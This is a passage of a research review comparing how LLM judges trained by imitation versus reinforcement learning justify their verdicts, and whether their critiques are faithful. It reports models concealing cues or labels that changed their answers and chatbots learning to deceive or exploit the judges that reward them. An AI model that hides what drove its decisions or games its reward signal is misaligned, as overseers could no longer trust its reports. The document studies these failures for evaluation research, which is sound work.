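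The smaller judge's spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3 and rose slightly on the other two sets. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy rose enough, from 82.7% to 89.2%, that it was right for the right reasons more often than before. The larger judge's critiques started out better than the smaller judge's but ended up close to them in quality. Two models are too few to show whether larger judges generally decline more.

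The other three judges were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3, scoring between 73.2% and 75.1%, but the quality of their critiques differed greatly. The main version of RM-R1 wrote the best critiques, and it was the only one of the three trained to imitate a stronger model's judging traces before reinforcement learning. This imitation may have protected its critiques, but the judges also started from different models. The main version of RM-R1 started from an ordinary Qwen2.5 model, while the other two started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. *R-Align* gives no scores for any of the three before reinforcement learning, so their critiques may already have differed at that point.

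Sun and colleagues found no decline in a related experiment. They first fine-tuned a judge on selected critiques from GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B, then trained it with DPO on pairs of better and worse outputs. In some pairs, both critiques reached the same correct verdict but differed in quality. When they left those pairs out, the judge's reasons still matched human ones slightly better than before training (0.2212 against 0.2059). With those pairs included, the score was 0.2624.

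The judge trained without those pairs had already learned to copy selected critiques, so it doesn't cleanly show the effect of training on verdicts alone. Critique quality may also have influenced which of the remaining pairs it trained on. Still, the result suggests that training on correct verdicts doesn't always cause the decline, and that the decline depends on the training method and the starting point.

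### Do better reasons make a better teacher?

A judge's critiques may matter even to developers who never read them if judges that give poor reasons train worse chatbots. To test this, the StepFun team used different judges to train the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot. The chatbot received a reward of +1 when the judge preferred its answer to a fixed reference answer, and −1 otherwise. The team then averaged the chatbot's results on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, code and conversation.

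On the HelpSteer3 test set, the share of pairs that a judge got right for the right reasons correlated at 0.947 with the chatbot's later results, compared with 0.366 for the judge's plain accuracy. The other two test sets showed a similar contrast.

These correlations come from only seven judges: the six versions of Qwen3 in the table and RRM-32B. The chatbot trained with RRM-32B got much worse during training even though its reward kept rising, and this judge strongly affects the comparison. Without it, the published scores for the other six give correlations of about 0.90 for right verdicts with right reasons and 0.81 for accuracy. The remaining gap is too small to mean much with six judges.

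The results at 14 billion parameters also complicate the claim. Verdict-only training raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%, but the chatbot trained by that judge averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 for the chatbot trained by the original judge. The judges trained on the combined reward did give better reasons, and their chatbots had the highest average at each size. But as with the verdicts on JudgeBench, the extra training signal could have improved both the reasons and the verdicts.

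### Soundness is not faithfulness

A further problem is that some of the reference critiques in *R-Align* are post-hoc by design. For RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference, which record only which answer was better, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the critiques after seeing the label. Its instructions were to conclude that the labelled answer was better and, if it found no important difference, to justify the choice by tone, brevity or formatting. The references for HelpSteer3 have a firmer basis because Gemini 3 Pro merged three human reviews of each pair of answers.

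Gemini 3 Pro, which also graded the judges' critiques, including its own, had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of any model. Its rate on PPE Preference was 1.6%, although its verdicts there were less accurate than those of the untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. Gemini's critiques may be very good, but the measure may also be biased toward critiques that resemble them.

The StepFun team checked Gemini's grading against human judgments on 53 HelpSteer3 critiques, all by a single judge, and found close agreement. The check did not cover the references that Gemini wrote from labels. Any bias towards Gemini's style should matter less when comparing one judge before and after training than when comparing judges from different groups. The rise for the 14-billion-parameter judge on HelpSteer3 is therefore better evidence than the gap between RRM-32B and RM-R1.

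Sun and colleagues' method, Decision Certificate Supervision, scores critiques without comparing them to reference critiques. It gives separate scores for whether a critique's claims are true, whether it covers the issues that matter, and whether its verdict follows from what it says. To check these scores, they altered 2,000 judgments in known ways and counted how often each score dropped. When they reversed the verdict and left the critique unchanged, the score for true claims dropped in only 1.0% of cases, while the score for whether the verdict follows dropped in 95.5%. When they replaced real evidence with invented details, the score for true claims dropped in 90.5% of cases and the score for whether the verdict follows dropped in 19.5%. A developer who measures only whether the claims are true will therefore miss nearly every contradiction between a critique and its verdict.

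Judges trained with these scores also gave more accurate verdicts than judges trained on verdicts alone from the same data. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.0% for a Llama model and from 73.5% to 76.2% for a Qwen model. On JudgeBench, where a judge had to be right in both orders of the two responses, it rose from 39.1% to 42.6% for Llama and from 48.3% to 52.0% for Qwen. Each JudgeBench gain was only about a dozen pairs.

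In another test, Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed. The Llama judge's critique reflected the change 88.9% of the time after training, compared with 64.5% before. This shows that the critique responds to the answers, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that the critiques reflect how the judge reaches its verdict.

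The same limit applies to the comparisons with reference reasons. Wang and colleagues take the rise in one-sided praise as a sign that the judge often picks a winner first and praises it afterwards. But a judge that compared the two answers and then mentioned only the winner's strengths would produce the same kind of text.

A worse critique can be more faithful. Suppose verdict-only training teaches a judge to choose between the Tips slogans by their style, and it writes, "A is punchier." That reason is poor because it ignores the missing name and the character limit, but it accurately reports why the judge chose A. Another judge, rewarded for giving the reasons a person would give, may learn to write about the name and the limit while still choosing by style. Its critique would score far higher on Wang and colleagues' measure and would not count as spuriously correct, but it would be less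 faithful.

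## Tests of whether the critique produces the verdict

To test whether a critique produces the verdict, a researcher has to change something the judge reads, writes or computes and see whether the verdict changes too. Scoring the critique's text won't reveal whether the judge decided for other reasons. This limit applies both to SCOTT's simulatability, which measures how well a rationale predicts the answer, and to rationale consistency, which compares a judge's reasons with a person's.

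Two 2023 papers on question-answering models set the pattern for these tests, as Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues recount in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025). In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts and checked whether the models mentioned them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues inserted errors and made other changes to a model's written reasoning, then checked whether its answer changed. The same tests work on judges, with the critique as the reasoning and the verdict as the answer.

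### Asking for the verdict first

The simplest test is to run the judge twice on each pair of answers, once for a verdict alone and once for a critique followed by a verdict, and count how often the two verdicts agree. With two options, even unrelated verdicts would agree about half the time. A judge that samples its output will also sometimes give different verdicts when nothing has changed.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues use a finer version. They stop a model after each step of its reasoning, tell it to answer from what it has written so far, and record the probability of the answer it eventually gives:

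c_i = P(final answer | question, first i steps)

If c_i starts high and stays flat, the written steps did little to change the answer. If c_i climbs, the steps probably helped produce the answer.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared how consistent judges' verdicts were with and without a prior explanation. Verdicts were generally less consistent without one. On the harder comparisons, consistency fell by 52% for Qwen3-30B but held steady or improved for top models such as DeepSeek-V3. This fits the earlier argument that weaker models need their written reasoning more.

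Judges that always reason before answering can't take the test without changes to it. *SLMJury* (2026) gave judges 10 tokens for a quick verdict, and these models used all 10 before reaching one. A researcher can force such a model to answer immediately, but a bad answer may then mean only that the model has never learned to answer that way.

When the two verdicts agree, the critique wasn't needed to reach that verdict, but it may still describe the decision accurately. For example, a judge can choose slogan A because slogan B is far too long, and only then write a critique giving that reason.

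### Cutting or replacing the critique

In this test, the judge writes a critique, and the researcher edits it before the judge gives its verdict. The researcher can cut the critique short, insert a mistake, or replace it with one that supports the other answer.

Cutting part of a critique removes reasons but also leaves the judge fewer tokens to compute with, so a changed verdict doesn't show that the missing reasons mattered. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene in a situation, therefore compares the full reasoning with a truncated copy and with neutral filler. If a judge does as well with filler as with its own critique, it needs the format or the extra tokens, not the critique's content.

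The researcher also has to remove any sentence that names the winner, such as the closing line that Prometheus learned from GPT-4. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) ran into this problem when it used the verdict token's probability to test whether a judge had considered another verdict. The judge had already committed to a verdict in the preceding prose, so the token only repeated it.

Researchers disagree about how well this test measures faithfulness. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite one group that questions its validity and another that argues reasoning can be faithful without causing the answer. The judge also might never have written the substituted critique itself. If the judge picks slogan B after reading a substituted argument for it, then text can sway the judge, but the judge's own critiques may always support whichever slogan it would have picked without them.

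*Why2Speak* also turns the test into a training reward:

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and dep is 1 if the model's decision after its full reasoning differs from its decision after the truncated copy. A model that is right both with truncated reasoning and with full reasoning earns 1, while one that is right only with full reasoning earns 1.3. The reward could therefore teach a model to rely on its reasoning, or just to answer badly when that reasoning is truncated.

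### An invented example with 1,000 pairs

In an invented example, a researcher runs both tests on one judge with 1,000 pairs of answers. When the researcher replaces the judge's critique with one that favours the answer the judge had rejected, the judge's verdict follows the new critique in 920 cases. When the researcher asks for a verdict before the judge writes anything, that verdict matches the judge's normal final verdict in 950 cases.

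Taken alone, 920 suggests that the critique controls the verdict, and 950 suggests that the critique is decoration. The two results are compatible. At most 80 pairs fail the first test and at most 50 fail the second, so in at least 870 pairs the judge both follows a substituted critique and ends where it began. It reads its critique, but the critique it writes for itself nearly always supports its first choice:

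first preference → critique → verdict

This is the post-hoc pattern that imitation may encourage, and the substitution test alone would miss it.

The two numbers together don't measure faithfulness either. Suppose two judges each score 920 and 950, but one forms its first preference from the name and the limit, like judge 1 in the slogan example, and the other from the order of the answers, like judge 3. Only the first judge's critiques are faithful, even though both judges' critiques may read the same.

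| Follows a substituted critique | First verdict matches final verdict | Likely explanation | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually | Usually | The critique carries a preference the judge already had | What produced the preference |
| Usually | Often not | Writing the critique helps to decide the verdict | Whether the critique leaves out other influences |
| Rarely | Usually | The judge decides from the answers and ignores the critique | Whether the stated reasons happen to be the real ones |
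| Rarely | Often not | Unstable verdicts, or a judge that needs extra tokens but not their content | What the verdict depends on |

If most of the 50 changed verdicts went from wrong to right, the critiques help the judge on the hard cases, even though they make no difference to its verdicts on the other 950 pairs.

### Planting a cue

In a cue test, researchers add a known influence and check whether the model reports it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) use multiple-choice questions. They ask a question normally and record the answer, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They keep only the cases where the model switches to D. Another model then checks whether the written reasoning says that the professor's opinion made the difference,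 rather than just repeating the opinion.

Some of those switches happen by chance. The models changed their answers about 10% to 30% of the time with the cues, and about 1% to 5% of the time without any real influence, so even a perfectly faithful model would sometimes switch without crediting the cue. Lewis-Lim and colleagues correct for this by dividing the rate at which models credit the cue by the share of switches that chance can't explain.

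This test can prove that a particular explanation left out something important, but it can't prove that an explanation is faithful. The result also depends on which cue the researcher chooses, and models' explanations mention some cues much more often than others.

### Judges and their cues

In tests on judges, the cue is usually a label on the answers. *The Silent Judge* (2025) told GPT-4o and a Gemini model that one answer was new (2025) and the other old (1950), then swapped the labels. It also tried labels attributing each answer to a human, a language model or an unknown source. It measured the effect as the shift in how often the judge picked the first answer when the labels changed. A judge that picks the first answer 58% of the time when it is labeled new and 42% when it is labeled old has a shift of 16 points.

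On a set of creative writing, the shift towards "new" was 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Both judges also favoured answers labelled as human. None of their explanations, under any condition, gave a label as a reason. A faithful judge would mention the label sometimes, though not every time, because it changed only some of the verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found the same kind of gap in a larger study, though its judges acknowledged the labels slightly more often. Their verdicts shifted more on creative writing than on factual explanations, and they acknowledged the labels less often there.

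In the experiment with labelled summaries described earlier, Tapwal and colleagues looked at how the judges' explanations changed with the labels. They had one language model write two paraphrased summaries of each document. Two people compared 100 of these pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. Five general chat models then judged 1,000 pairs with no labels, with labels that credited summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older software, and with those labels swapped.

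| Judge | Chose summary 1, no labels | Chose summary 1, labels shown | Chose summary 1, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% |

Labels had a large effect, but it isn't clear why. If the judges had simply favoured the words "language model", swapping the labels should have moved their preference to summary 2, but it didn't. The paper describes the swapped-label results as anchoring in one place and as resistance to the labels in another. These results are therefore weak evidence about what the judges were responding to.

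For pairs where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues compared each explanation with the one written without labels. They represented the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and measured the distance between the two lists, from 0 for identical texts to 1 for opposites. The distances were 0.75 to 0.81. On the formula given, the two explanations would be close to opposite in meaning, which is implausible for comments on the same summaries. The figures may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount.

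A second measure tests whether an explanation's wording is closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. Mistral scored about 0.43 and Llama 0.25 to 0.35, while the other three judges scored 0.10 or less. A judge that openly wrote "I prefer summary 1 because a language model wrote it" would count as more biased and get no credit for honesty.

As with JudgeLM, the standard prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict. In Proof-Before-Preference, a method that Tapwal and colleagues propose, the judge first writes notes that quote the texts, the researcher locks the notes, and the judge scores the summaries from them. With labels shown, judges using this method called 82.5% to 92.5% of the pairs ties and split the rest almost evenly. Under the standard prompt, which also allowed ties, they never declared one. When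 the researchers corrected the swapped labels after a verdict, judges using the standard prompt changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for Proof-Before-Preference. Making a judge collect its evidence first seems to protect the verdict from an irrelevant label, though much of the benefit comes from the judge calling more ties.

### Changing the judge's activations

In the last kind of test, a researcher edits the judge's activations while the judge runs to check which ones affect the verdict. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a language model produces for each token.

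Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 41 judges by copying activations from one run to another. They ran a judge on a pair of answers, then ran it again with the answers in the opposite order. At one layer, they copied the activations from the second run into the first, at the position where the judge gives its verdict, and let the first run finish. They repeated this at 10 depths and recorded the shallowest one at which the verdict flipped for more than half of the pairs. The median was 58% of the way through the network, or about layer 23 of 40. The estimate is rough because each judge had only 8 to 12 pairs, and for two of the 41 judges the verdict didn't flip for more than half of the pairs at any depth tested.

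The researchers decoded the activations at each layer with the model's own output step. The verdict was usually not yet readable at 58% depth, and the final verdict first appeared at a median depth of 91%. In 34 of 39 judges, the researchers could change the verdict at an earlier layer than the layer where it first became readable.

This depth refers to layers within the computation of one token, not to progress through a critique. Mukherjee and Sitaram read the verdict directly from the probabilities of the verdict tokens and don't describe the judges writing a critique first, so their main result can't show whether a critique produces the verdict. A researcher could test that by editing the activations at the critique's tokens and leaving those at the question and answers unchanged. The paper's appendix has more relevant evidence, a rate of about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit". This is apparently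 the share of cases in which a judge's verdict was already set before it reasoned in writing, but the paper doesn't explain how it measured this.

The paper keeps three claims apart:

- **Decoding:** a researcher can predict the better answer from the judge's activations.
- **Influence:** changing the activations changes the verdict.
- **Use:** the judge relies on that information when it reaches its own verdict.

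Mukherjee and Sitaram claim the first two and leave the third open. On test pairs where the worse answer looks better, the verdicts of 50 judges matched human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time, and still 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. The activations therefore held information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect. Such a judge could plausibly describe a real fault in its critique while basing its verdict on length. Evidence of influence doesn't settle the matter either, since an edit can push the network towards a verdict by a route it wouldn't normally take.

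The method can reveal a bias that the critique does not show. Disabling a few of the components that pass information between tokens reduced the judges' preference for one position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen components. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) also found that activations before the verdict predict whether a judge will change its verdict when the answers are swapped. It tested four judges and claims only that these activations predict the change, not that the judges use them.

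The 50 judges include several trained on a teacher model's outputs: two versions of Prometheus, JudgeLM, and three general models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. They also include QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, but none was trained by reinforcement learning on its verdicts, as J1 and RM-R1 were. The paper doesn't name the 41 judges whose activations were edited, and it doesn't break down the depth results by training method.

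### Distilled and RL-trained reasoning models

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare training methods in general-purpose models that answer multiple-choice questions. They tested three ordinary instruction-tuned models, two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and three models trained to imitate R1's reasoning traces. Most questions came from areas, such as common sense, where written reasoning usually adds little accuracy.

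The distilled models changed their first answer after reasoning in 65% of cases on average, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. Accuracy figures for three 32-billion-parameter Qwen models suggest that this gap may overstate how much more the written reasoning matters after imitation than after reinforcement learning.

| | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
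|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fine-tuning and human feedback | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Imitation of R1's traces |
| Common-sense questions, before and after reasoning | 87%, 86% | 84%, 87% | 19%, 86% |
| Law-school reading questions, before and after | 87%, 82% | 85%, 90% | 86%, 86% |
| Law-school logic puzzles, before and after | 34%, 36% | 40%, 93% | 37%, 80% |
| Admission of the professor cue, common sense | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
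| Admission of the professor cue, graduate science | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Admission of the hidden-answer cue, common sense | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Admission of the hidden-answer cue, graduate science | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Before reasoning, the distilled model scored 19% on common-sense questions with five options, where guessing would give 20%. Yet it answered 86% of the reading questions correctly without reasoning. A model that can do that can surely beat chance on simple common-sense questions, so the low score may reflect trouble answering immediately rather than a lack of knowledge. If its first answers were arbitrary, about 80% of them would differ from the final answers, whatever the reasoning contributed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues instead conclude that the distilled models depend on their reasoning to do well, noting that these models were also much less certain at the start.

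The type of question seems to matter as much as the training. Reasoning raised QwQ's score by 53 points on the logic puzzles and by almost nothing on the common-sense questions. Its reasoning helps produce the answer when the answer has to be worked out.

How often the models admitted to the cues follows a different pattern. The instruction-tuned models almost never admitted to either the professor's opinion or the hidden-answer cue, a tag in the prompt that appears to give away the correct option. The reasoning models admitted to both fairly often. The distilled models admitted to the professor's opinion about as often as the reasoning models did, but the two smaller ones scored only 0.00 to 0.07 on the hidden tag. The distilled models seem to have picked up the habit of discussing an openly stated opinion through imitation, but the small ones seem to have picked up very little of the habit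 of disclosing a hidden cue.

Reasoning could also influence the answer without being honest about the cue, or be honest without influencing the answer. In the smaller distilled models, confidence in the cued answer often rose during reasoning that never mentioned the cue. In the reasoning models, that confidence started high and stayed there, even when the reasoning openly credited the cue. The distilled models' confidence often jumped at the last step, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues take as a sign that the whole trace was necessary. But if that step only states the answer, the jump may be the same transcription that *Cherry-pick Override* describes.

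Chua and Evans found a larger gap between models that share a base. DeepSeek-R1 admitted the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model. The reasoning versions of Qwen and Gemini reached 47% and 68%, while no ordinary model exceeded 13%. R1's rate fell to 25% when the cue was a black square beside the suggested option. When a user just asked "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero.

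Chua and Evans's explanation is that R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers and so did little to encourage reasoning that looks good. Developers usually train ordinary chat models with a reward model that scores the whole response, including the reasoning. To see what such a scorer might encourage, Chua and Evans had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that had both followed a cue. GPT-4o strongly preferred responses that didn't admit following the cue. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the real reward models.

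Even the higher rates of admission are not high. According to Tapwal and colleagues, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that advanced reasoning models seldom revealed hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

Comparing finished models also can't show how admission changes during reinforcement learning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tracks admission as models train on arithmetic problems that come with a hint. The hint is right 75% of the time, so a model can reach about 75% accuracy by copying it. The paper compares ordinary reinforcement learning with four modified methods designed to make the answer depend on the written reasoning, and reports that the modified methods made the reasoning more faithful. For a judge, the stray formatting marker in the Skywork pairs would be a similar shortcut.

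### How far this carries over to judges

Common-sense questions are a reasonable stand-in for judging, because a capable model can often answer them immediately and then write a plausible justification. Some of the models also overlap, since the Reward Reasoning Models and one version of RM-R1 started from R1-distilled Qwen models.

Distilled reasoning models seem to rely on their own text, but this finding applies less well to distilled judges such as Prometheus and Auto-J. R1 wrote its traces, including doubts and corrections, while working toward an answer, so a student that imitates them may learn to work through a problem in writing. Prometheus's feedback can't teach a student how GPT-4 reached a score, because the score came first, so the reasoning models are a poor guide to what Prometheus does.

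The evidence on reinforcement learning is also indirect. R1 learned mainly from problems with checkable answers, where careful reasoning may increase reward more than it does for a judge that can rely on length or style. None of these studies runs the tests on a distilled judge and an RL-trained judge built from the same base model, so they can't separate the effect of the training method from those of the starting model and the data.

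Chua and Evans' explanation implies that a verdict-only reward does not directly reward a judge for hiding that it chose a slogan for its punchy style. The combined rewards that improved critiques in the experiments at Alibaba and StepFun favour the reasons a person would have given, which would never include "I chose A because it came first".

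## Experiments that train judges both ways

A fair comparison would train the same base model twice on the same questions, once to copy a stronger model's critiques and once by reinforcement learning, and then test whether each judge's verdicts depend on its critiques. Several teams have trained judges in roughly this way and measured the accuracy of their verdicts, and sometimes how well those verdicts held up under pressure. None edited a critique to see whether the verdict changed, or measured spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts that come with the wrong reasons.

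### Copying GPT-4's judgments or only its scores

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, ran a nearly matched comparison of the two methods. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on JudgeLM's training data, in which GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10. One version of each model learned to reproduce GPT-4's judgments through supervised fine-tuning. The other, JudgeLRM, was trained with GRPO using only GPT-4's scores.

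JudgeLRM's reward adds up four parts:

| Part | Condition | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The reasoning and the scores are inside the required markers | 1, falling to −1 for serious errors |
| Ranking | The judge ranks the two answers as GPT-4 did | 2, otherwise −1.5 |
| Closeness | Both scores match GPT-4's exactly | 1 |
| | The ranking is right and the scores are off by at most 2 points in total | 0.6 |
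| Margin | The ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's | 0.2 |

Suppose GPT-4 scored two answers 8 and 5. A judge that scores them 7 and 5 gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 0.6 = 3.6. A judge that scores them 9 and 4 gets 3.8, because its gap is wider than GPT-4's. An exact match gets 4.2. This reward is more detailed than a reward of 1 or 0, but it doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning.

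| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4 (JudgeLM test set) | Agreement with people (PandaLM test set) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, no judge training | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned | 83.6% | 70.6% |
| JudgeLRM 3B | 83.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no judge training | 76.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 82.0% | 73.6% |
| JudgeLRM 7B | 83.7% | 78.3% |

The two methods scored almost the same when GPT-4 supplied the labels. When people supplied them, JudgeLRM led by about 70 pairs out of 1,000 at the smaller model size and 47 at the larger. PandaLM's questions also differ from those in the training set, so the lead could come from handling unfamiliar questions better as much as from matching people's judgments better.

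Chen and colleagues attribute the lead to reasoning. They sorted PandaLM's questions into five domains and estimated what share of the questions in each domain require reasoning to judge. They then compared gains in F1, an accuracy measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases.

| Domain | Items that need reasoning | F1 gain from fine-tuning | JudgeLRM's lead over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
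| Office software | 6.7% | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networks | 11.5% | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 2.3 points less than JudgeLRM's 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Everyday tasks | 24.2% | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 5.6 | 4.5 |

Fine-tuning gained 14.1 points in the search domain. Across the five domains, it helped less where more items needed reasoning, but the correlation is only moderate (R² = 0.53, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). With only five domains, a trend that strong would appear by chance about one time in six. JudgeLRM's lead over fine-tuning correlates much more closely with the share of items that need reasoning (R² = 0.95).

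The estimates of which items need reasoning are shaky, however, because they come from ratings, apparently by a language model. In one published example, with two proposed solutions to x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, the rater gave the task 3 out of 10 for reasoning and called x = 2 a correct solution, although the only real solution is x = 4.

The larger problem is the order of the output. In the only sample that the paper prints from a fine-tuned judge, the scores come before the explanation, as in JudgeLM's own format, so the explanation can't have influenced the scores. JudgeLRM, however, reasons before it scores. The experiment therefore changes both the training method and the position of the reasoning, and either could explain why JudgeLRM did better on items that require reasoning.

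That sample concerns study notes on American history. One answer is a repetitive paragraph that dates the country's founding to 1775, and the other is a list of 14 correctly dated events. The fine-tuned judge gave both a 5 and called both accurate. JudgeLRM pointed out the wrong date and gave them 2 and 9, in line with the human annotators. Its critique is sound and consistent, but nobody checked whether the wrong date affected its score.

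Chen and colleagues also tested robustness by swapping the order of the answers. The 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM kept its verdict 84.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for its base model and 73.5% for the original JudgeLM. They give no figure for the matched fine-tuned judge, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

### With and without a teacher's head start

Like RM-R1's ablation, *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge gains from imitating a teacher before reinforcement learning. Its judge, TIR-Judge, can write short Python programs and read their output before giving a verdict. For example, it could count the characters in the Tips slogans with one line of code.

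Both versions of TIR-Judge start from the same Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and use the same 26,000 or so training examples. TIR-Judge-Distill first learns to imitate about 10,000 outputs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with correct verdicts, and then goes through reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher and starts with reinforcement learning. It then writes four outputs for each question, and the team keeps those with a correct verdict, valid formatting and working code. The team fine-tunes the original model to imitate the most efficient of these outputs, then repeats the reinforcement learning.

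In both versions, an output earns 1 if its verdict, format and code are all correct, 0.1 if only the verdict is correct, and 0 if the verdict is wrong. The table shows accuracy when the judge chooses between two answers.

| Test | Distill 4B | Zero 4B | Distill 8B | Zero 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 71.3% | 76.3% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 73.7% | 70.3% | 74.3% | 68.9% |
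| CodeJudgeBench | 69.8% | 70.8% | 70.0% | 69.3% |
| RewardBench | 87.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 78.0% | 80.8% | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| JudgeBench | 70.5% | 73.7% | 72.6% | 72.0% |

Neither version is better overall. When the judges scored one answer at a time, Zero did better than the other version on all six tests at the smaller size, but on only one at the larger size.

The kind of task seems to matter more. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers, the larger distilled version scored 58.1% on precise instructions, against 45.6% for Zero. On mathematics, Zero did better, scoring 84.1% against 72.7%. The smaller judges showed the same pattern. The distilled judges may have learned which requirements to check from Gemini's examples, but Zero also went through extra rounds of training, so the teacher isn't the only difference.

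Xu and colleagues measured only accuracy, but using code also changes what a reader can check. In one of their examples, a user wants a letter in all capitals that uses O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge-Zero's program counted 58 Os in one answer and 60 in the other, and found lower-case letters in the second. The judge chose the first. The untrained Qwen3 model counted without code and got 23 and 20. It then wrote that the answer with 20 had more and chose it.

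A program returns the same count whichever answer the judge already prefers, so the judge can't easily make up this part of the critique. The judge still decides what to count and whether to act on the result. A researcher could test whether the judge acts on the count by changing the number the program prints and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### When the teacher also grades the result

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Meta and Yale, reports the experiment that most clearly separates imitation from reinforcement learning. The team used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as both the teacher and the reference judge. The model wrote the reasoning traces that the student judges copied, supplied the correct scores for training, and graded the final results.

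The students were Qwen3 models that score one answer from 0 to 9. If s is the reference score and ŝ is the student's, the reward for a valid score is

reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

When the reference score is 7, a student that gives a 5 receives a reward of 0.95, and one that gives a 0 receives 0.40. Output without a valid score receives −1.

One set of judges learned to copy the teacher's traces and scores and then trained on this reward, while another set trained on the reward alone. In the first set, reinforcement learning mainly fixed formatting. It reduced the share of malformed outputs, such as those in which the model kept repeating itself, from 5–10% to less than 1%. These judges are therefore close to purely distilled ones.

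Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the reference judge using Krippendorff's alpha, shown here on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 85.94 | 89.34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | 85.99 |

On a test set of 738 examples, the two kinds of judge differed only slightly at the smaller size. They differed much more when the team used them to train chatbots. Chatbots trained against the RL-only judges earned increasingly high rewards from those judges, but their scores from the reference judge fell. Chatbots trained against the distilled judges learned to deceive the reference judge and ended with high scores from it.

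Since gpt-oss-120b was both the teacher and the reference judge, a high score may only show that the student inherited its teacher's weaknesses. A chatbot that learns to exploit such a weakness in the student will also score well with the teacher. RL-only judges have weaknesses too, but if the teacher doesn't share them, it will give chatbots that exploit them lower scores. The chatbots' scores therefore measure how closely each judge resembles gpt-oss-120b. Finding out which judge trains better chatbots would require an independent grader, such as a panel of people.

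Ordinary agreement scores miss this resemblance. The team also trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to give scores without reasoning, and supplied it with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b. Its agreement with the reference judge was 89.72, slightly above the distilled 8-billion-parameter judge's 89.34. But chatbots trained against it got worse by the reference judge's measure, as did those trained against the RL-only judges. Copying the teacher's traces seems to pass on something about how it judges that copying its scores does not.

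Part of that may simply be length. The team also distilled 8-billion-parameter judges from shorter traces by the same teacher:

| Teacher's reasoning effort | Average length of the judge's trace | Agreement with the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 85.99 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.34 |

With medium-length traces, the distilled judge agreed with the reference judge exactly as well as the RL-only judge of the same size, so its advantage in the main comparison depends on copying long traces. The advantage also depends on the distilled judge's size. Chatbots trained against a distilled judge with 1.7 billion parameters still got worse by the reference judge's measure, though less so than those trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

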